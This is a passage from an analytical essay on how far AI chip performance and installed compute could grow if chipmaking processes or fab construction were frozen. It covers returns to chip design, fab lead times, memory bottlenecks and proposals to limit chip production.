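| Without number formats (8.8-fold) | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Without number formats or sparsity (4.4-fold) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

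Most of the gain in the top row comes from shrinking number formats, a source that is nearly used up, so the loop may not accelerate as easily as that row suggests. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, call it implausible that formats could keep shrinking, and estimate that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The lower rows may also be too high, since they include the one-off gain from adding matrix units.

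Recent chips show a similar pattern. 16-bit speed per square millimetre rose 26% in the two years from the H100 to the GB200, which are made on almost the same process. If Nvidia's design effort grew by more than 26% over those two years, the return on that effort was below one.

The return to design from now on is plausibly about 0.5 to 1.6, but this range is very uncertain because it depends on an assumed growth in effort and on one company's history. The threshold of one lies well inside the range, so Forethought's 65% doesn't apply to design on a fixed process, and even a 50% chance seems high.

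The exact return matters less than one might think, because the loop would have so little room to run. Suppose that designers could still improve performance per wafer 20-fold. This is an illustration, well above the 3- to 9-fold gain that Dally's remaining factors suggest. Twenty-fold is 4.3 doublings. In the simple model above, the pace of research at the end, compared with the start, is 20^(1 − 1/r):

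| Doublings of performance per doubling of research | Pace of research after a 20-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 5 (Forethought's figure for all hardware research) | 11 times |
| 1.6 | 3.1 times |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | One-twentieth |

At the top of the range for design gains, the loop would about triple in speed before it ran out of improvements. Even that assumes AI companies replace all their old chips with the new ones. A 10-fold or 100-fold speed-up in chip design would have to come mostly from other sources, such as better AI software or using more of the world's existing chips for the work.

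The simple model also sets no limit on total improvement, although it makes each improvement harder than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) attributes this to the equations that economists usually choose, and mentions the best possible silicon chip as one real limit that AI progress could reach. With a fixed manufacturing process, that limit is lower, and returns would probably fall sharply as designers approached it.

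### How long a 20-fold gain would last

If AI systems made chip research 10 or 100 times as fast, how long that pace could last would depend on the ordinary rate of progress.

Forecasters have often used a doubling time of 2.3 years. This figure comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grew by 36% per year and credited manufacturing and specialised design jointly. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the performance buyers got per dollar grew by 49% per year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits per value, so a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doesn't count as progress.

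This rate still includes more than design gains. Using the H100's 2025 price, the GB200 offers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but only 1.26 times as much per square millimetre. Most of the difference comes from pricing, because Nvidia charges roughly 1.4 times as much for a package with twice the silicon. Under a full freeze, a lower price would move chips from one buyer to another without adding computing power. The last two rows of the table therefore use the gains from the H100 to the GB200, which are closer to the effect of design alone.

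| Ordinary rate of progress | Doubling time | Time to use up 20-fold | At 10 times the pace | At 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.7 years | 7.3 years | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| Older estimate | 2.3 years | 10 years | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| H100 to GB200, per joule | 3.6 years | 16 years | 19 months | 8 weeks |
| H100 to GB200, per mm² | 6.1 years | 26 years | 32 months | 14 weeks |

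The amount left to discover limits how long a research speed-up can last, but not its initial pace. Research could run at 100 times its normal pace even if only a twofold gain remained, but the speed-up would end within days or weeks. More headroom would prolong it only slightly. Raising the remaining gain from 20-fold to 100-fold adds 2.3 doublings, which would take another two weeks at 100 times the normal pace, given a normal doubling time of 1.7 years.

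It is also unclear whether 100 times as many AI researchers would work 100 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that any number of researchers can do this. In chip design, thousands of AI systems could rewrite thousands of circuits at once, but they couldn't finish laying out the chip before someone had chosen its architecture.

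### Waiting for the fab

Ord calls the time one round of a feedback loop takes its generation time. One of his examples is AI designing better chips for current manufacturing processes. He shows mathematically that growth can head towards infinity at a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, however large the gain in each round. Ord doesn't expect anything to become infinite in practice, but the result shows why the length of a round matters so much in forecasting explosive growth.

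In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If the first doubling takes two years, AI researchers running on the new computers work twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, then three. After four years, the model reaches infinite speed. If the total improvement were capped at 20-fold, the process would stop after about 3.8 years. Manufacturing time would limit it even sooner, because the fourth doubling takes only three months, while making a chip can take up to four months, according to ASML.

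However fast designers think, each generation of chips takes at least four months because of the time in the fab. How much this matters depends on how often designers need to test their ideas on real chips. The next table treats the 1.7-year doubling time as pure research time and adds four months for each chip made. In the middle column, designers work out the whole 20-fold gain in simulation and make one final chip. In the last column, they need a working chip after every doubling, or five in all.

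| Pace of research | One chip at the end | A new chip after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 13 months | 29 months |
| 100 times normal | 5 months | 21 months |
| Infinitely fast | 4 months | 20 months |

At 100 times the normal pace, research takes less than one month of these totals, and making the chips takes the rest. Speeding up research further would hardly shorten the totals.

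Four months is also optimistic for a complicated chip. OpenAI planned on about a year between tape-out and first deployment for Jalapeño, and five rounds of that length would take about five years. AI could shorten some of this, for instance by testing the first chips and writing their software faster. It could also improve simulations so that fewer rounds are needed. Designers can prepare the next chip while the last one is still in the fab, but AI can't learn from a chip until it has been made.

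Customers wait even longer to benefit, because a better chip takes time to make up a large share of purchases after it goes on sale. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew by only 6% per year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

Shulman drew a similar conclusion. He thought the equivalent of a million people working on chip design would quickly find the improvements possible on TSMC's existing processes. But he considered these improvements less important for an intelligence explosion than software, because a better design helps only chips made afterwards, while better software can immediately run on every installed GPU.

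### What 20 times the compute would do for AI research

Chip designers might use up their headroom in weeks and still leave AI researchers with far more computing power. How much faster AI research would then go depends on how much it needs computing power compared with other things. A common way to model this is

*research speed = (compute)^a × (everything else)*

where the exponent *a* lies between 0, if compute doesn't matter, and 1, if research speeds up in proportion to compute.

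| Exponent | Speed-up from 20 times the compute | Speed-up from 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8.1 | 25 |

Some evidence supports the low end. An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) splits OpenAI's research input into researchers and computing power for experiments. It uses an estimate that gives researchers a weight of 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for compute. With an exponent of 0.33, 20 times the compute speeds up research 2.7-fold, or less if researchers get in each other's way. The 0.5 and 0.7 in the table are illustrative.

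The exponent of 0.33 applies when the number of researchers is fixed. If AI systems do the research, the same chips run both the researchers and the experiments, so 20 times the compute can increase both 20-fold. The exponent then depends only on how well researchers can work in parallel. With an exponent of 0.7, 20 times the compute would make progress about eight times as fast. If parallel work were perfect, progress would be 20 times as fast. The exponent could therefore exceed 0.7 after full automation, though experiments that have to wait for one another's results would lower it.

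In the equations that Whitfill and colleagues use, a research speed-up from better chip design fades because researchers soon find the easier improvements and then face harder ones. Sustaining the faster pace would require compute to keep growing, but a 20-fold gain from chip design happens only once. Their estimates imply that a lasting 20-fold increase in experimental compute alone would eventually make algorithms about 2.6 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, or about 17 times as efficient if there were also 20 times as many researchers. In either case, research would then return to its earlier pace.

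Whitfill and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that computing power for experiments, rather than human or AI labour, limits progress in algorithms. They point out that this assumption rules out a self-accelerating software loop. If extra AI labour does help enough, a more efficient AI system can run more copies of itself on the same chips, and the loop might keep going without new hardware. Forethought gives that a chance of about 50%. In that case better chips would speed up the loop, but it wouldn't depend on them to continue.

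### A sceptical forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued that hardware would delay AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They judged computers to be about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) less efficient than brains in both cost and energy, and expected hardware to improve by no more than about two OOMs in 15 years, mostly through chip design. They doubted that AI would speed this up much, because energy efficiency was already close to what semiconductor physics allows.

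An improvement of two OOMs in 15 years equals growth of 36% per year, the same as Rahman's older trend. Hardware has improved slightly faster so far. Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold (0.40 OOMs) from the first quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, while growth of 36% per year would have given 0.37 OOMs. At the fitted rate of 49% per year, chips would pass the 2-OOM limit after about 11.5 years and reach 2.6 OOMs after 15.

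The longer record is consistent with the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude, in nine years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast looks somewhat too low, but three years are not enough to refute it, since 36% is also the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval. Their prediction that chip design would provide most of the gains fits Blackwell, which Nvidia made on nearly the same process as Hopper, although much of Blackwell's gain per dollar came from pricing. Epoch AI's series ends too early to test their doubts about AI speeding up progress, because chips like Jalapeño had not yet reached data centres. Two orders of magnitude would be a very optimistic forecast under a full freeze. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected much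 of that gain to come from chip design, but they didn't assume that processes would stand still.

### Software gains multiply hardware gains

A forecast of slow hardware progress says little about AI progress as a whole, because better software multiplies whatever the hardware can do. Whitfill and colleagues write this as

*effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × compute*

If designers make chips 20 times as good and researchers make algorithms 10 times as efficient, AI developers can do what would once have taken 200 times the compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the same relationship to find how much algorithms contributed to falling prices. It measures how quickly the price of running openly available models falls, then divides that rate by the improvement in hardware prices.

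Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 20-fold gain from chip design equals about 2.4 years of software progress. The compute used to train leading language models has grown even faster, by fivefold per year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a 20-fold gain equals less than two years of that growth.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for software by treating the compute that AI needs as very uncertain, with an 80% chance that it is within 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of the human brain's. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold per year for 15 years, they would add about 8 OOMs, four times as many as in the hardware forecast. Nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving that fast for that long, but Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 OOMs in total, compared with 1.3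 OOMs for a 20-fold gain in chip design.

Chip design could still matter if the software loop is just short of accelerating by itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that make one another more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so no single field has to do this alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the research in other fields led to explosive growth within six years. Better chip designs on a fixed manufacturing process could add to this feedback, but only until the few doublings available from design ran out.

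Multiplying chip gains by software gains can also overstate the total. Smaller number formats and sparsity need both new circuits and new training methods, so a forecaster who counts their full benefit under both chips and software will overestimate progress. Software progress also depends partly on growth in compute. If the supply of compute stopped growing, the 3.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms would probably slow down too, unless AI researchers could make up for the experiments that more compute would have allowed.

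## How long current processes could be improved if no new fabs were built

If everyone stopped building fabs and the existing ones kept running at the same rate, installed compute would still grow for years, because the fabs would keep adding chips to those already in use. The newer chips could also have better designs.

If companies could still finish the fabs they had begun, output would keep rising for about two years or longer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites data on 635 fab projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, gives two to four years or more for TSMC's advanced fabs. The calculations below assume that unfinished fabs stay unfinished.

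### What could cause a halt

Most proposals to limit chipmaking are either stricter or looser than a ban on new fabs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would control sales of chipmaking equipment and could cap the yearly output of AI chips, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. If monitoring proved infeasible, governments could instead ban all new AI chips. The 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes going further, by shutting down advanced fabs and getting rid of existing AI chips.

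*Slowing Moore’s Law* argued earlier that governments could slow computing by controlling fabs. It claimed that worldwide regulation of fabs could delay brain emulation, the computer simulation of a human brain, because advanced fabs are expensive and easy for governments to find and stop.

Other plans let factories keep making AI chips. One is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, auditors in the factories would check that new chips go to licensed data centres. A commenter on the scenario preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and guessed that these would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

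A war over Taiwan would probably reduce chip output rather than hold it at its current level. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

Chipmakers could also run out of money for new fabs. Fortune (2025) warned that advanced chipmaking could become unsustainable if the AI boom ended, because each new process costs more and improves chips less. But a slump would also reduce orders for AI chips, so they would no longer fill the existing fabs. Money is not the obstacle at present. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that fabs cost little compared with what companies already spend on AI hardware, and that Nvidia could afford to subsidise whole new processes. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the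 AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

### How much of the world's capacity AI already uses

Epoch AI estimated how much of three inputs the largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. A logic die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so the estimate counts the wafers that went into chips shipped that year.

| Input | World supply for 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
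|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 3.2 to 3.5 million | About 12% |
| Wafers for CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 | Over 90% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

Twelve per cent of the logic wafers is about 400,000. In early 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia's AI chips used very roughly 20,000 wafers a year. The comparison is loose because the lower figure covers one company and the higher figure covers four, but AI chip production clearly grew much faster than fab capacity. This was possible because AI chips started with a tiny share of the market and their designers could outbid phone makers.

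That room is shrinking. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity would reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's figure for a year earlier is 65,000 to 75,000. If AI's use of logic wafers grows at the same rate as packaging capacity, and the supply of logic wafers doesn't change, AI's share would be about 20% in 2026. *Measured from the feed* (2026) also forecasts that the share will rise considerably as AI chips move to 3 nm. These figures exclude the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres, which also use logic wafers.

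TSMC has little spare capacity at 3 nm. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028.

### Installed compute after a halt

Installed compute is the sum of everything fabs have produced over the last *L* years, where *L* is how long a chip stays in use. Suppose that output had been growing *g*-fold per year and had reached a rate of *P* when construction stopped. Then

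*installed compute at the halt = P × (1 − g^(−L)) ÷ ln g*

*installed compute L years later = P × L*

With 2.7-fold growth and a five-year life, the first formula gives almost exactly *P*, so the world's AI chips would equal about one year of output at the rate the fabs had just reached. After five more years at that rate, they would equal five years of output, so installed compute would have grown fivefold without better designs or new fabs.

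The table compares this with two harsher cases. In one, output drops by 80% at the halt, as it might in a war. In the other, governments ban new AI chips.

| Years after the halt | Output stays constant | Output drops by 80% | No new AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

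Even a complete ban would hardly reduce installed compute for two years, because most of the chips would be nearly new. In reality the decline would be more gradual, since chips don't all fail after exactly five years. A cap at replacement level, roughly what Scher and colleagues have in mind, would be far stricter than a halt to fab construction, because replacing every chip as it failed would take on average only a fifth of the output the fabs had reached.

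The fivefold figure depends mostly on how long chips last. It falls to 3.1 if they last three years and rises to 7 if they last seven. The growth rate before the halt matters less. CNAS says AI compute production has been growing more than threefold per year, and threefold growth would give a factor of 5.5. If fabs produced only at last year's average rate, rather than the higher rate at the end of that year, the increase would be 3.2-fold.

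If output instead kept growing 2.7-fold per year, installed compute would be 143 times as high after five years. A halt would therefore slow growth sharply within two or three years, though total compute would keep rising.

### More AI chips from the same fabs

AI companies could respond by buying wafers that would otherwise go to phones and PCs. If logic wafers were the only limit, raising AI's share of them from 20% to 50% would give 2.5 times as many chips. Epoch AI considers outbidding other customers easier than waiting for new capacity. But TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it worries that AI demand could collapse. Long contracts also make some wafers unavailable at any price.

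Memory sets a tighter limit. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the standard working memory of phones and PCs, so memory makers can shift wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. According to CNAS, AI already accounts for most DRAM demand. Taking all the DRAM that other devices use would therefore less than double AI's supply. HBM also needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The shift has already hurt other buyers. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

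Reallocation could therefore add at most a factor of two, unless designers found ways to use less memory per chip. Better yield, the share of dies that work, could add a little more. Assuming 80% of dies work now, perfect manufacturing would give 1.25 times as many working dies. Multiplying these factors by the fivefold growth from accumulation gives 5 × 2 × 1.25 = 12.5.

Keeping chips in use longer would help only later. At the halt, chips more than five years old would make up less than 1% of installed compute, so keeping them would add little. If owners then kept chips for seven years, installed compute would be 5.9 times its starting level after five years, rather than 5.0 times, and 7.0 times after seven years. Owners do keep chips longer when new ones are scarce. CNAS reports that Meta is extending the life of some older data centres because it can't get enough new servers, and that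 H100s cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier.

A single company's compute could grow faster than the world's total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that one AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A company that went from 10% to 40% would quadruple its compute even if the world's stock of chips stayed the same. A halt to fab construction would therefore limit the largest training runs later than it limited the world's total compute.

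### Adding better designs

Suppose installed compute has levelled off and fabs start making a chip twice as good. After a year, a fifth of the installed chips are new, so total compute is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times what it was. The total takes five years to double, whereas software that made every chip twice as productive would double it at once. Retiring old chips early wouldn't speed up the change, because the fabs can't make replacements any faster.

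To estimate how long design improvements could continue, take the same illustrative 20-fold remaining gain as in the discussion of research speed-ups. If each generation of chips delivers 1.6 times as much per wafer as the last, the number of generations is

*ln 20 ÷ ln 1.6 = 6.4*

With a new generation every 18 months, that takes 9.6 years. If AI helped cut the interval to nine months, roughly how long OpenAI says Jalapeño took from initial design to tape-out, it would take 4.8 years. The fabs would then need another five years to replace all the older chips, for a total of about 15 years with the 18-month interval or 10 with the nine-month one. The next table shows installed compute relative to its level at the halt, assuming smooth design progress and leaving out reallocation and better yield.

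| Years after the halt | No better designs | New generation every 18 months | New generation every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12 | 35 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 57 | 100 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 100 | 100 |

Better designs make little difference in the first two years, when most of the growth comes from accumulating more chips. Later they matter much more than accumulation. The final 100-fold increase is a 5-fold increase from accumulation multiplied by a 20-fold increase from better designs.

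The duration is sensitive to all three assumptions. Each cell below gives two figures for the years of design progress, the first with a new generation every 18 months and the second with one every nine months. Replacing the old chips would take another five years in each case.

| Gain per generation | 5-fold headroom | 20-fold headroom | 100-fold headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 10 or 5 | 19 or 10 | 30 or 15 |
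| 1.6 | 5 or 2.6 | 10 or 5 | 15 or 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 or 1.7 | 6.5 or 3.2 | 10 or 5 |

Nvidia's 1.26-fold gain per square millimetre from the H100 to the GB200 took two years, not 18 months. That is about 12% per year, a third of the 37% per year implied by a 1.6-fold gain every 18 months. Design progress may therefore last longer than ten years if a 20-fold gain really remains. If only a fivefold gain remains, progress could end within about five years at the optimistic 37% rate.

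Gains would probably also shrink with each generation. Suppose the first generation gains 1.6-fold and each later one adds 84% as many doublings as the one before. The total gain would approach a limit of about 20-fold. With 18-month generations, reaching tenfold would take 13 years, compared with about seven if every generation gained 1.6-fold. Improvement would slow gradually rather than stop at a particular date, and companies might stop paying for new designs well before they had exhausted the possibilities.

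### Better memory under a logic freeze

The 20-fold gain would be worth much less if memory stood still. Take a program that spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory. By the formula in *Defying Moore*, making only the arithmetic 20 times as fast gives

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 20) = 1.9

If part of the gain came from halving the size of each number, the chip would also need to fetch only half as many bytes, and the speed-up would be 3.6-fold.

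Under the logic freeze, HBM could keep getting faster. If the speed of each stack kept growing at the 24% per year it has averaged since 2013, HBM would be about eight times as fast after ten years. The same program would then run 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ÷ 20) = 11 times as fast. For work that depends heavily on memory, better memory could multiply what chip designers achieve on a frozen logic process by about six.

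In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin made a similar argument about AI as a whole. Over 20 years, arithmetic had become 90,000 times as fast, while DRAM bandwidth had grown only 30-fold. If memory kept to that trend and developers did not let the time spent on data transfers more than double, the compute used in a training run could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. That forecast was much too low because companies put far more HBM into their systems. CNAS says total HBM bandwidth has grown more than fourfold per year. If nobody could build new memory fabs, though, companies could no longer add HBM so quickly, and Constantin's reasoning would apply much better.

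### Refitting existing fabs

Under the construction freeze, fab owners could still install newer processes in old buildings, as TSMC already does. The gains from a refit can be calculated from estimates in *Defying Moore*. The peak arithmetic figures are for clock speeds that rise as much as the faster transistors allow, and the last column is for unchanged memory bandwidth.

| Refit | Circuits per area | Peak arithmetic per wafer | Speed on a typical language model |
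|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 3 nm | 2.9 times | 4.7 times | 1.45 times |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |

Refitting a 7 nm fab would help AI companies most, because few of their chips use 7 nm now, so they would gain more wafers as well as a better process. The table omits two ways a refit would reduce output. A line makes nothing while workers replace its machines. The same building would also make fewer wafers at 3 nm than at 7 nm, because each one needs more processing, which is one reason a 3 nm wafer costs 1.55 times as much.

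Clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, would set the outer limit. CNAS says the years needed to build them are a main reason chipmakers can't expand quickly. During a construction freeze, every new machine would have to replace an old one.

A new process takes five to seven years to develop, so existing fabs could be refitted for a newer process perhaps twice during a ten-year freeze on new fabs. If each refit raised peak arithmetic per wafer 1.8-fold, as the move from 5 nm to 3 nm did, two refits would raise it 3.2-fold and increase the 20-fold gain from better design to about 65-fold. Designers improving chips by 37% per year would need 3.7 years to achieve the same 3.2-fold gain. The 3.2-fold estimate may be too high, because each new process has brought a smaller improvement than the one before.

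### Which bottleneck comes first

The tightest bottleneck has changed almost every year. Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did. CNAS now describes logic wafers as one of the tightest constraints, along with memory. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* predicted that electricity would run short first and chip manufacturing second. By 2026, according to CNAS, chips had become scarcer than power for the industry as a whole, though not for every company.

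If no new fabs were built, memory would probably run short first. Packaging plants aren't fabs, so companies could keep building them. Logic makers could refit their fabs and shift wafers from phone chips to AI chips. Memory makers would gain less from either step, because memory density has hardly improved in a decade and AI already uses most of their DRAM. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of AI chip designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Part of that rise reflects larger memories on each chip rather than scarcity. But the head of SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030 even with new fabs.

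| Version of "fixed" | What it adds to the full freeze | Likely first bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Nothing | Memory bandwidth |
| Logic freeze | About 6-fold for work that spends half its time on memory | Logic wafers |
| Construction freeze | About 3-fold in peak arithmetic over ten years, and up to 2-fold from reallocation | Memory wafers |

Electricity would become a problem more slowly than it does today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that AI would use about as much electricity in 2026 as Austria or Finland. If the number of similar chips grew fivefold over five years, they would need five times as much by the end. Better designs wouldn't add to that if they did more work for the same power. Refitting could add to it, because *Defying Moore* estimates that a circuit uses as much power at 3 nm as at 5 nm. A chip with 1.6 times as many circuits would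 then draw 1.6 times the power.

### Growth if companies kept building fabs

Without a halt, production could grow much further before it reached a limit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects 373 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031. It assumes around 700 EUV lithography machines by then, which could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. The projected AI chips would use nearly half of that capacity. AI chipmakers could then gain little more by outbidding phone makers for production, and further growth would depend on new machines and fabs.

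In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone could raise cumulative global compute above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. They still consider a large expansion plausible.

A rough calculation puts a halt in fab construction on the same scale. AI chips took about 400,000 logic wafers in 2025. If each wafer yielded 50 working dies and each die performed 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, about the same as an H100, the year's output was 2 × 10²² operations per second. If output grew 2.7-fold in 2026 and fab construction stopped at the end of that year, installed compute would then be about 8.5 × 10²² operations per second. The table shows the total operations all installed chips could perform from then until the end of 2034 if they never stood idle.

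| Path | Cumulative operations, 2027 to 2034 |
|---|---|
| Halt, no better designs | 0.8 × 10³² |
| Halt, new generation every 18 months | 2 × 10³² |
| Halt, new generation every 9 months | 6 × 10³² |
| Output keeps growing 2.7-fold per year | 76 × 10³² |
| Ceiling from Negele and colleagues | 10,000 × 10³² |

The starting figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the gaps between most of the rows are larger than that. Even with a new design every nine months, a halt would leave the world with about a twelfth of the compute it would have had if output had kept growing. The shortage of skilled people doesn't seem to limit that growth before 2034, since the ceiling is more than 100 times higher. The difference would be greater in the longer run, as Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.
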